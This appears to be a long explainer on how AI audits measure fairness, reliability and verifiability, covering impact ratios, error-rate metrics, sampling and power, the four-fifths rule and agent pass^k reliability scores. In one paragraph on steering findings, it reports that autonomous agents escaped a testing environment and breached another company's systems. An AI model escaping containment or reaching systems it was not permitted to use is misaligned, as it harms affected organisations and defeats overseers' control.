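# Measuring fairness, reliability and verifiability in AI audits: metrics and sampling rules

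## What does an AI audit measure, and what makes its finding defensible?

In an AI audit, an auditor tests a claim about an AI system against evidence and reports whether the claim holds. The claim may concern fairness (the system treats groups of people alike), reliability (it keeps working as intended) or verifiability (an outsider can check what the company asserts about it). Nobody can observe fairness directly, so the auditor chooses a number to stand in for it (a metric), estimates that number from a limited set of cases, and decides whether the result is good enough. The company, a regulator or a court may dispute any of these choices.

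Four parties have a stake in an AI audit: the company that builds or uses the system and holds most of the data, the auditor who plans and runs the tests, the regulator who may act on the report, and the people the system judges, such as job applicants. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum that can demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. Regulators can act as that forum, and so can groups of affected people who start their own audit and publish the findings. However, the company often chooses its own auditor. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024), which governs audits of very large online platforms and search engines, defines the auditor as an organisation that the audited company has contracted.

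Demand for AI audits has grown quickly. In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models, and California has created a registry of AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. New York City already requires bias audits of hiring tools. Audit methods have not kept pace with this demand. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list the lack of clear standards for an effective audit among the field's known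 problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes building evaluations that measure what the assessor intends as "notoriously difficult".

### From a word to a finding

A hypothetical employer uses a tool to screen résumés. The tool forwards some applications to a recruiter and rejects the rest. In one year it handled 20,000 applications, 10,000 from women and 10,000 from men, and the employer logged the decisions. The employer says the tool is fair. An auditor has to make several choices to test that claim, and a poor choice at any step can undermine the finding.

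| Link | What the auditor settles | How the finding can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Screening should be fair to women and men | Older applicants have the real grievance, and the auditor never looks at age |
| Claim | The tool selects no group at less than 80% of the top group's rate | The employer goes on advertising "a fair tool", which is a much wider claim |
| Metric | The impact ratio: a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group | The ratio looks good while the tool forwards weak female candidates and rejects strong ones |
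| Tolerance | A ratio of at least 0.80 | The auditor sees 0.78 and then decides that 0.75 was acceptable all along |
| Population | All 20,000 applications of the year | The vendor changed the model in September, and the auditor tested only later decisions |
| Sample | Cases drawn at random from the log | The log omits applicants whom an earlier filter had removed |
| Estimate | The ratio in the sample, with its margin of error | The auditor reports 0.83 and leaves out a margin that reaches down to 0.65 |
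| Decision | Pass, fail or inconclusive, by a rule written in advance | The auditor files an inconclusive result as a pass |

Being careful at a later link does not fix a mistake at an earlier one. For example, a sample ten times as large estimates the impact ratio more precisely but does not show whether the tool picked the right women. This is one reason to settle the early links before anyone sees data. The European Commission requires the auditor to design the methods, including the "materiality threshold" (its term for the tolerance), before starting any audit procedure, and to describe any later change in the report.

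The tolerance also has to allow for some error. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) notes that machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances. An auditor who tolerated no failures would fail nearly every such system, given enough cases. Statistics cannot determine how much error is acceptable, because that is a judgement about consequences.

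If the employer's log is complete and accurate and records each applicant's group, the auditor can and should count all 20,000 decisions. Sampling is useful when cases need checking, which takes time because someone has to compare the log entry with the original application, confirm the applicant's group, or judge whether a rejected person met the job's requirements. Sampling also matters when the claim covers people outside the log, such as next year's applicants.

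### Three words of different kinds

An auditor has to look at different things to assess fairness, reliability and verifiability, although policy documents list the three together as if they were the same kind of measurement.

In audits that concern groups, auditors measure fairness by comparing outcomes. They need selection rates for at least two groups, and the smaller group usually limits the precision of the comparison. Reliability concerns repeated behaviour, meaning whether a résumé screener gives the same résumé the same answer on different days, and how often it breaks down over a thousand résumés. Verifiability concerns the evidence for a claim. If the employer deletes the screener's log every week, nobody will be able to show that the tool is fair, even if it is. Success on one count implies little about the others. A screener that rejects every woman every time is consistent but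 unfair, and an intact log makes the unfairness easy to prove.

Official definitions don't fully settle what an AI audit should measure. The US standards agency NIST takes its definition of reliability from an international standard: the ability to perform as required, "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is an excerpt from a framework that the agency is now revising. On fairness, it mentions equality, equity, harmful bias and discrimination, and warns that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and may shift with the application. It adds that a system with roughly balanced predictions across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. Its list of trustworthiness characteristics doesn't include verifiability; the nearest entry is "accountable and transparent".

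By contrast, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) covers verifiability but leaves fairness out of its list of example characteristics. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", and explains that verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. It also gives two definitions of reliability. One, from cybersecurity, is "consistent intended behaviour and results". The other is NIST's, with a note that the time interval can be in calendar time, operating cycles or distance, and that the units should always be clear. An auditor of the screener who follows the cybersecurity definition might submit the same résumé twenty times, while one who follows NIST's would count failures over a month of ordinary use.

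Neither NIST nor ISO/IEC sets required values for these terms. NIST leaves both the metrics and their thresholds to "human judgment". ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) sets out equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality in separate clauses. These metrics compare groups in different ways and can give different results for the same tool. An auditor who reports that a screener is "fair in line with NIST" has therefore not yet made a claim that a second auditor could test.

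### What a sample can settle

Suppose the auditor draws 200 men and 200 women at random from the screener's log and checks each case. The tool selected 60 of the men (30%) and 45 of the women (22.5%). The impact ratio in the sample is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75, below the tolerance of 0.80.

A sample ratio of 0.75 does not by itself show a violation. Another random sample would have given a somewhat different ratio, because samples differ from their population by chance, which is called sampling error. If the true ratio for the year were exactly 0.80, about one in three samples of this size would still have a ratio of 0.75 or less.

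A confidence interval expresses how large the sampling error may be. For a ratio of two rates, the usual approximation works on the logarithm, whose standard error is

√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of cases. Here it comes to 0.17. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 0.75, and converting back, gives a 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.05. The "95%" describes the method: if auditors drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. This particular interval has room for a serious violation and for perfect equality.

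The auditor starts from a presumption, the null hypothesis, and keeps it unless the data make it implausible. A violation test presumes that the tool complies, and a compliance test presumes that it does not. These 400 applications do not give the auditor enough evidence to show that the tool breaks the tolerance, or the employer enough to show that it meets it, so neither test rejects its presumption. A company that wants a clean report and a regulator that wants a strict one can therefore both cite the same data, which is why the audit plan has to state the presumption in advance.

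An auditor can wrongly fault a tool that meets the tolerance (a false alarm) or wrongly clear one that exceeds it (a false pass). Auditors commonly set up a violation test so that a tool exactly at the tolerance has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Statistical power is the chance that the test detects a violation of a given size. If the true ratio is 0.70, with the tool selecting 30% of men and 21% of women, a test with 200 cases from each group detects the violation only about 19% of the time. If the auditor treats "no violation shown" as clearance, the other 81% are false passes. Even with 1,000 cases from each group, the power would be only a little over one half.

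A compliance test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the tool complies. It limits the chance of passing a noncompliant tool to 5%, but a compliant tool can still fail because the sample is too small. With 200 cases from each group, a screener with a true selection rate of 30% in both groups has only about a 43% chance of passing. To interpret "a 5% error rate" in an audit report, readers therefore need to know which error the auditor limited.

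### Audit risk

All of these calculations assume that the log is accurate. Auditors use the term audit risk for the chance of a wrong conclusion from any cause, and the European Commission divides it into three parts. Its definitions apply to online platforms, but they are easy to apply to the screener too.

- Inherent risk is the risk of non-compliance that comes with the system, its use and its setting. A screener that learned from the past decisions of a mostly male firm carries a good deal of it.
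- Control risk is the risk that the company's own checks fail to prevent, or to find and correct in time, a misstatement. The term covers deliberate and accidental errors in the data given to the auditor, and also in the testing environment. An employer who never compares its log with the original applications runs a high control risk.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor, too, misses a misstatement that matters.

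Financial auditors often multiply inherent, control and detection risk to estimate audit risk. If the auditor puts the screener's inherent risk at 40% and its control risk at 50%, keeping audit risk to 5% requires a detection risk of at most 0.05 / (0.40 × 0.50) = 25%. The test with 200 cases from each group missed a true ratio of 0.70 about 81% of the time, which would put audit risk near 16%. The inherent and control risk figures are judgements, and the calculation covers only false passes. The Commission asks auditors to consider all three risks but gives no formula for combining them. The calculation still helps auditors decide where to direct effort, because they have little influence over inherent and control risk during the audit but can reduce detection risk with more cases or better tests.

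A larger sample does not reduce every cause of detection risk. If the employer has removed unfavorable entries from the log, even a sample of 10,000 will produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

The Commission wants auditors to reach "reasonable assurance", which it defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance, based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. The definition sets no percentage, so 95% confidence, a statistical convention, does not by itself satisfy the rule. Auditors who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why in their report. An auditor who relied on the 400-case sample would need to include that explanation.

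### What "defensible" means

A finding is defensible when another competent auditor could repeat the procedure, the report states the error rates, and the company could not steer the result. A defensible finding can still be wrong. For example, a well-run violation test with a 5% error limit will sometimes fault a tool exactly at the tolerance. The employer can fairly raise that possibility, but not claim that the auditor picked cases to suit the verdict or hid how often the method errs.

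A second auditor who repeats the procedure on a fresh sample of 400 applications might find 0.82 where the first found 0.75, and the intervals are wide enough that the two results do not conflict. To repeat the procedure, the second auditor needs the written rule for drawing cases, the definition of "selected", the tolerance and the reasons for the sample size. The Commission's rules on sampling require the report to include a justification of that size.

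Steering is harder to rule out, because a company can influence a finding without altering any records. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the scope was limited to seven questions agreed beforehand, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether another question would have changed the findings, though these limits don't show that the investigators got anything wrong.

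The European rules forbid a company from influencing the auditor's choice of methods, tests or conclusions, but they also require the auditor to define the audit criteria from information the company supplies, including the benchmarks it already uses to monitor itself. If these rules applied to the screener, the employer would propose the 0.80 benchmark. An auditor who found that the tool met this benchmark but thought the benchmark too lax would have to issue a "positive with comments" conclusion and put the objection in the comments.

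## Which numbers stand in for fairness?

The employer's benchmark of 0.80 applies to one metric, the impact ratio. An auditor who chose a different metric could reach the opposite verdict on the same decisions. Most fairness metrics compare groups by how often the tool selects their members or how often it is wrong about them. In a paired-input test, by contrast, the auditor changes only the name on a résumé, or another sign of group membership, and checks whether the decision changes.

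Suppose a screening tool handles 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. An applicant is "qualified" if they met the job's written requirements, and the auditor knows who did. The tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and passed | 400 | 240 |
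| Unqualified and passed | 100 | 140 |
| All passed | 500 | 380 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Precision (share of those passed who are qualified) | 80% | 63% |

Qualified applicants have the same chance of passing in both groups, and so do unqualified ones. Yet the impact ratio is 38 / 50 = 0.76, which fails the employer's benchmark. Among the applicants the tool passes, 20% of those from group A are unqualified, compared with 37% of those from group B. All of these figures are correct, and an auditor could use them to write a favourable or an unfavourable report.

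### Selection rates

In the formulas below, D = 1 means that the tool selects the applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant is qualified, and P(D = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the tool selects. The selection-rate difference is

P(D = 1 | A) − P(D = 1 | B),

or 12 percentage points in the example. Researchers call a difference of zero demographic parity. In the same notation, the impact ratio is

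P(D = 1 | B) / P(D = 1 | A).

Both metrics need only a log of decisions and each applicant's group. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) points out that an auditor can compute demographic parity without true labels, which here means without knowing who was qualified. This makes selection rates easy to compare, and biased judgements of merit cannot distort them. But an auditor can use them only to claim that the tool passes the groups at similar rates. A tool that selected its 380 applicants from group B by lottery would have the same impact ratio as the one in the table.

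The ratio and the difference can also rank two tools in opposite orders. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare an employer who hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one who hires 90% and 73%. The first employer has a ratio of 0.75 and a gap of half a percentage point. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and a gap of 17 points, so it passes a 0.80 benchmark although it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white ones. An auditor who sets the tolerance as a ratio should therefore work out what gap that ratio allows at the tool's usual selection rate.

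The choice of applicant pool can change either metric a great deal. Suppose the tool screens for two jobs, passing 50% of both men and women for the first and 20% of both for the second. If 800 of 1,000 men apply for the first job and 800 of 1,000 women for the second, the tool passes 44% of the men and 26% of the women overall, a ratio of 0.59. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* that a disparity in pooled rates can even reverse within sub-populations, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Watkins and Chen (2024) note in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that some discrimination claims failed in court because the comparison population was too broad.

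### Error rates

Equal opportunity means that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in every group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B).

Equalised odds requires this and also the same equality for unqualified applicants (Y = 0). The tool in the table meets both conditions, with rates of 80% for qualified applicants and 20% for unqualified applicants in every group.

Many people who call a hiring tool fair mean that a qualified applicant's chances do not depend on group, and equal opportunity measures this. It does not cover unqualified applicants. If a tool passed qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups, but passed 20% of unqualified applicants from group A and 5% from group B, it would satisfy equal opportunity but not equalised odds. That difference may be minor in hiring, but when a system flags benefit claims as fraudulent, the main harm is flagging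 innocent people, and an auditor would want to compare how often this happens in each group.

These metrics require labels for rejected applicants as well as selected ones, and those labels are often hard to get. An auditor can check a rejected applicant's résumé against written requirements, but nobody knows how that applicant would have performed in the job. Raghavan and Kim observe that developers can make comparisons that are impossible after the fact, because their training data include outcomes. However, those comparisons describe the people in the training data, who may differ from this year's applicants.

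### Precision and calibration

Precision is the share of selected applicants in each group who are qualified, P(Y = 1 | D = 1). Measuring it requires labels only for selected applicants, which an employer may collect anyway through interviews. Equal precision supports the claim that a pass means the same thing for both groups. In the table, precision differs between the groups, and a recruiter who noticed this might start to distrust group B's passes, including the 240 that went to qualified applicants.

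Many tools produce a score, and the employer picks a cut-off. Calibration by group means that for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s.

If a score is calibrated within each group, 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 should be qualified in each group. To check this, the auditor sorts scores into bands and compares each band's average score with the share of qualified applicants in it. The auditor therefore needs labels across the whole range of scores, including low ones. Calibration supports little beyond the claim that users can read the score as a probability for members of either group. A tool that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated, since 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. With a cut-off of 0.4, it would select all of group A and nobody from group B.

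Raghavan and Kim show that when a tool scores candidates, the gap in selection rates depends on the cut-off, so an employer could choose a cut-off that equalises the rates while the ranking still favours one group. If recruiters work down the list from the top, a comparison at the cut-off misses most of the ranking's effect. The auditor has to find out how people use the score before deciding which decision to measure.

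### Changing only the name

Researchers have long tested human employers by sending them matched applications under different names. To run a paired-input test on a screener, the auditor takes n résumés, makes two versions of each that differ only in the cue, and submits both. Let f(x, a) be 1 if the tool passes résumé x with cue a, and 0 if it rejects it. The auditor can then compute

flip rate = (1/n) Σ |f(xᵢ, a) − f(xᵢ, b)|

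net difference = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ, a) − f(xᵢ, b)].

Suppose 30 of 500 résumés pass only under a man's name and 10 pass only under a woman's. The flip rate is 40 / 500 = 8%, and the net difference is 4 percentage points in favour of men. If neither name had an advantage, each of the 40 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

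The auditor must be able to submit inputs to the tool but needs no information about real applicants' groups or qualifications. The test supports the claim that the tool does not react to this cue on this kind of résumé. Because the two versions differ only in the cue, the test comes closer than any group comparison to showing that the cue itself caused a decision.

A tool can still pick up group membership from other details, such as a women's college or a gap in employment. The screener in the table could show no flips in a paired-name test and still select 50% of one group and 38% of the other. A tool could also mark down women's names but select men and women at equal rates because some other feature raised women's scores.

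Random variation in the tool's answers can inflate the flip rate. To measure this variation, the auditor submits some résumés twice, unchanged. If 6% of the identical pairs receive different decisions, most of an 8% flip rate is noise. Random variation affects the net difference less, because random flips go in both directions and tend to cancel out.

### Why the metrics conflict

Call the share of a group that is qualified its base rate, p. It is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of qualified applicants whom the tool passes and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of unqualified applicants whom it passes. Then

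selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

If TPR and FPR are equal across groups, the selection rates differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR), which in the table is (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.12. A tool with equalised odds can therefore have demographic parity only if the base rates are equal or if it passes qualified and unqualified applicants equally often, which makes it useless for screening.

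A similar conflict between error rates and precision came to light in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a high rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both could be right. For any group,

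FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR.

This follows from two ways of counting the unqualified people the tool passes. In a group of n people, the first count is FPR × (1 − p) × n. The second takes the number of qualified people who pass, TPR × p × n, and multiplies it by (1 − precision) / precision. The two counts must be equal, so if two groups have the same precision and TPR but different base rates, their FPRs have to differ, unless the tool passes no unqualified applicants.

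Suppose the employer in the table wants to raise group B's precision to 80% while still passing the 240 qualified applicants. The tool can then pass only 60 of group B's unqualified applicants instead of 140, which is 8.6% of that group's unqualified applicants, compared with 20% in group A. It would select 300 people from group B, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.60.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. If qualified people average y and unqualified people average x, then p = p × y +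 (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

For group A this gives x = 1 − y, and for group B it gives x = 0.43 × (1 − y). Both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, so the tool would have to score every applicant with certainty and always be right. The three conditions can therefore all hold only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates.

Both theorems concern exact equality, whereas audits use tolerances. If group B had 480 qualified applicants instead of 300, the same tool would have an impact ratio of 0.98 and precisions of 80% and 79%, and most auditors would pass it on every measure. With these error rates, the impact ratio drops below 0.80 only when less than a third of group B is qualified. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a tool can come close to equality on all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction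 is nearly perfect, but how close to equal or perfect they must be depends on the tolerances. Before the audit starts, an auditor can do this arithmetic with rough base rates to check whether any realistic tool could meet all the tolerances in the plan.

The base rates also depend on how the auditor defines "qualified". If the label comes from past ratings by managers who undervalued group B, the gap between 50% and 30% may partly reflect their bias, which equalised odds would then preserve.

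### Choosing from the harm, or reporting several

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe fairness notions as "sometimes mutually incompatible" and call for careful thought about the trade-offs. An auditor can respond by picking the metric that matches the harm at issue. If the complaint is that the tool turns away good candidates from one group, the auditor compares TPRs. Selection rates are better if nobody trusts the labels, or if the concern is a group's access to jobs, whatever the reason for the gap. If the complaint is that the tool penalises foreign-sounding names, the auditor runs a paired-input test.

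I find this approach sound as far as it goes, but harms fall on different people.

An auditor who chooses equal opportunity has decided that wrongful rejections, which harm applicants, matter more than wasted interviews, which harm the employer. The report should explain why.

The other response is to report several metrics. Raghavan and Kim favour a combination, partly because of what happens when developers target a single metric. They describe vendors who test a model for gaps in selection rates, remove the data attributes that contribute to the gaps, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. To raise the impact ratio in the table to 0.80, the employer needs to pass 20 more applicants from group B, qualified or not. Passing 20 of the 60 qualified applicants whom the tool had rejected would raise group B's precision to 65%, while passing 20 unqualified ones would lower it to 60%.

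When an audit reports several metrics, the company can advertise whichever looks best, and each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor can limit both problems by naming one metric in advance as the basis for the verdict and reporting the rest as context.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.80 benchmark comes from the enforcement of American employment law. Watkins and Chen trace it to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official justification for the number, but cite an account that it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters also wanted a check that enforcement staff could carry out without statistical training. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. At the time, the EEOC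 had up to 80,000 investigations a year to sort through.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. They may also find adverse impact in a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying, and they may discount a larger gap if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made the applicant pool unusual. In questions and answers that Watkins and Chen quote, the agencies call the ratio a "rule of thumb" and say it is not a legal definition.

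Courts have mostly agreed. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related, and the plaintiff can respond with a less discriminatory alternative. Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that courts may find disparate impact when the ratio is above four-fifths and may decline to find it when the ratio is lower. Courts look instead to significance tests, sometimes together with a measure of the size of the gap.

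This kind of significance test assumes that the tool selects both groups at the same rate. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one under that assumption, and 0.05 is a common cut-off. The first two rows below are Raghavan and Kim's examples, and the p-values come from a standard two-sided z-test.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
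| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,800 of 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.002 |

The smallest employer fails the four-fifths rule on almost no evidence. If it had selected one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would count against men instead. Even with 100 applicants from each group, the gap is not significant at the 5% level. The largest employer passes the rule comfortably, but its gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The p-value does not show whether a gap of two percentage points matters.

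An audit's violation test can also differ from the test a court would run. If the 2,000 applications in the two-group example were a random sample, the gap between 50% and 38% would be more than five standard errors from zero, which is very strong evidence of unequal rates. But a violation test with a tolerance of 0.80 starts from the assumption that the true ratio is at least 0.80, and a tool exactly at that limit would produce a sample ratio of 0.76 or lower about one time in six. So the auditor could not report a violation, but a plaintiff could still use the same data to show a disparity.

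### Where the rule stands now

The four-fifths rule is losing its federal backing. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*). The office argues that the guidelines allow liability for unequal outcomes without regard to likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. It objects specifically to the studies that employers must carry out to validate a selection procedure, and to the encouragement of affirmative action. It does not discuss the four-fifths ratio itself, but a low ratio matters under the guidelines mainly because it triggers the demand for validation.

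Agencies have begun to act on this view. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations effective 31 July. The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported a projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. It also reported the EEOC's statement that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. An auditor who cites the Guidelines should check whether the rescission has taken effect.

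The statute behind disparate-impact claims remains in force. Mondaq's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* notes that an executive order can change an agency's priorities but cannot repeal a law. The law firm Constangy, in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), expects liability to outlast the Guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel would narrow that liability to practices that suggest intentional discrimination, but it accepts statistics as one kind of evidence and does not address age discrimination. An employer can still adopt 0.80 as its own tolerance but should not present it as a federal safe harbour, which it never was.

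### When the output is text

The group metrics apply directly to a language model that answers yes or no. Biswas and colleagues define demographic parity as the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions, and treat the model as fair if the difference, in either direction, is within a set tolerance. They compare the same rates only among cases whose correct answer is yes to measure equal opportunity, and separately for each correct answer to measure equalised odds. As with a résumé screener, only demographic parity can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

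A "positive" prediction need not be favourable. In one of their tests, it meant flagging an online comment as toxic, and the share of comments flagged differed by about 23 percentage points between those about Christians and those about Muslims. Demographic parity alone cannot show whether the model wrongly flagged more of one set or whether that set contained more toxic comments. To find out, an auditor would need to know which comments were toxic and compare the error rates.

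Raghavan and Kim note that newer hiring tools extract skills from résumés or write about candidates in prose, and that tests of selection rates do not extend naturally to such outputs. Suppose a language model summarizes each résumé and a recruiter decides whom to interview. The auditor could measure the recruiter's decisions, which combine the effects of the model and the recruiter. Or the auditor could turn each summary into a yes or no, for example by having a grader mark whether it mentions leadership experience. The share of summaries that mention it then works like a selection rate. Among résumés that contain leadership experience, the share whose summaries mention it works like the TPR, and the auditor can compare it across groups.

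Paired-input tests need a similar adjustment, because a language model may word its summary differently each time even when the résumé is unchanged. The auditor can generate several summaries for each version and compare how often the feature appears under each name. With 200 résumés, two names and ten summaries per version, there are 4,000 summaries. If 62% of those under a man's name mention leadership and 55% of those under a woman's name do, the net difference is 7 percentage points. The margin of error should be based on the 200 résumés rather than the 4,000 summaries, because summaries of the same résumé are not independent cases. The result covers only the feature the grader marked. Summaries could mention leadership equally often under both names and still describe the same candidate as "decisive" under one and "supportive" under the other.

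## Which numbers stand in for reliability?

A reliability audit measures how much a language model's results vary between runs on the same résumé, which a paired-input test treats as noise. An applicant has reason to complain if the result depends on which day the employer ran the model, even if the model is usually right. Much of the recent work on this problem concerns AI agents, which use software to carry out multi-step tasks, such as looking up a booking and then issuing a refund.

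Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of attempts. The steady agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. The erratic agent has an independent 0.9 probability of solving each task on each attempt. If an auditor picks a task at random and runs it five times, the steady agent succeeds all five times with probability 0.90, and the erratic agent with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. An auditor who runs each task only once will see about 90% for both, and adding more tasks won't reveal the difference.

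Which agent is better depends on how people use it. The steady agent's owner can find out which tasks it fails and send those tasks to a person. That doesn't work for the erratic agent, but if someone checks its results and finds a failure, a second attempt usually succeeds.

### Repeated-success rates

Researchers write pass^k for the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, and pass@k for the chance that it succeeds at least once. If the agent succeeded c times in n runs of a task, the standard estimates are

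pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The auditor then averages over tasks.

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Its pass@8 is 100% and its pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. This pass^8 is a poor forecast for that one task, since an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time. The formula is right on average, but with ten runs of a single task it can only produce 0%, 2%, 20% or 100%, so it needs many tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead estimates the chance of k successes in a row by raising the observed success rate to the power k. This gives smoother numbers but overstates the reliability of erratic agents. If an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of five successes in a row is 3%, but the estimate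 from five runs averages 11%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested AI agents on 507 business workflows. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single runs and Kimi-K3 on 57.4%, while their rates for 20 successes in a row were 47.5% and 17.6%. If Claude Opus 5 had been equally likely to succeed on every workflow, its rate for 20 in a row would have been about 0.03%, so most of its successes came from workflows that it almost always completes. Kimi-K3 is much more erratic, which readers can't tell from the nine-point gap on single runs.

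A small gap between pass@k and pass^k can reflect consistent failure as well as consistent success. On 18 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash had no gap because it failed every attempt. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning, splits agreement between runs into the share of cases that the system always gets right and the share where it repeats the same wrong verdict. An auditor of the résumé screener should report both shares, because consistency doesn't help an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects every time.

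The auditor should also choose between the two rates according to how the system will run. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of software engineering, leaves out pass@k because its intended users don't want to retry until something works. The auditor also has to decide whether to count crashes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* excludes runs that failed because of infrastructure, such as a server outage, to measure the agent alone. That makes sense for comparing models, but an applicant whose résumé is lost in a server failure has still lost a chance at the job.

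### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Pass rates measure only success and failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power treat reliability and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

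| Dimension | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar measures |
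| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with altered data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a successful task has a higher stated confidence than a failed one |
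| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, among tasks that have one |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is an average of the scores for outcomes, actions and resources, and predictability is measured only by the Brier metric.

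### Consistency

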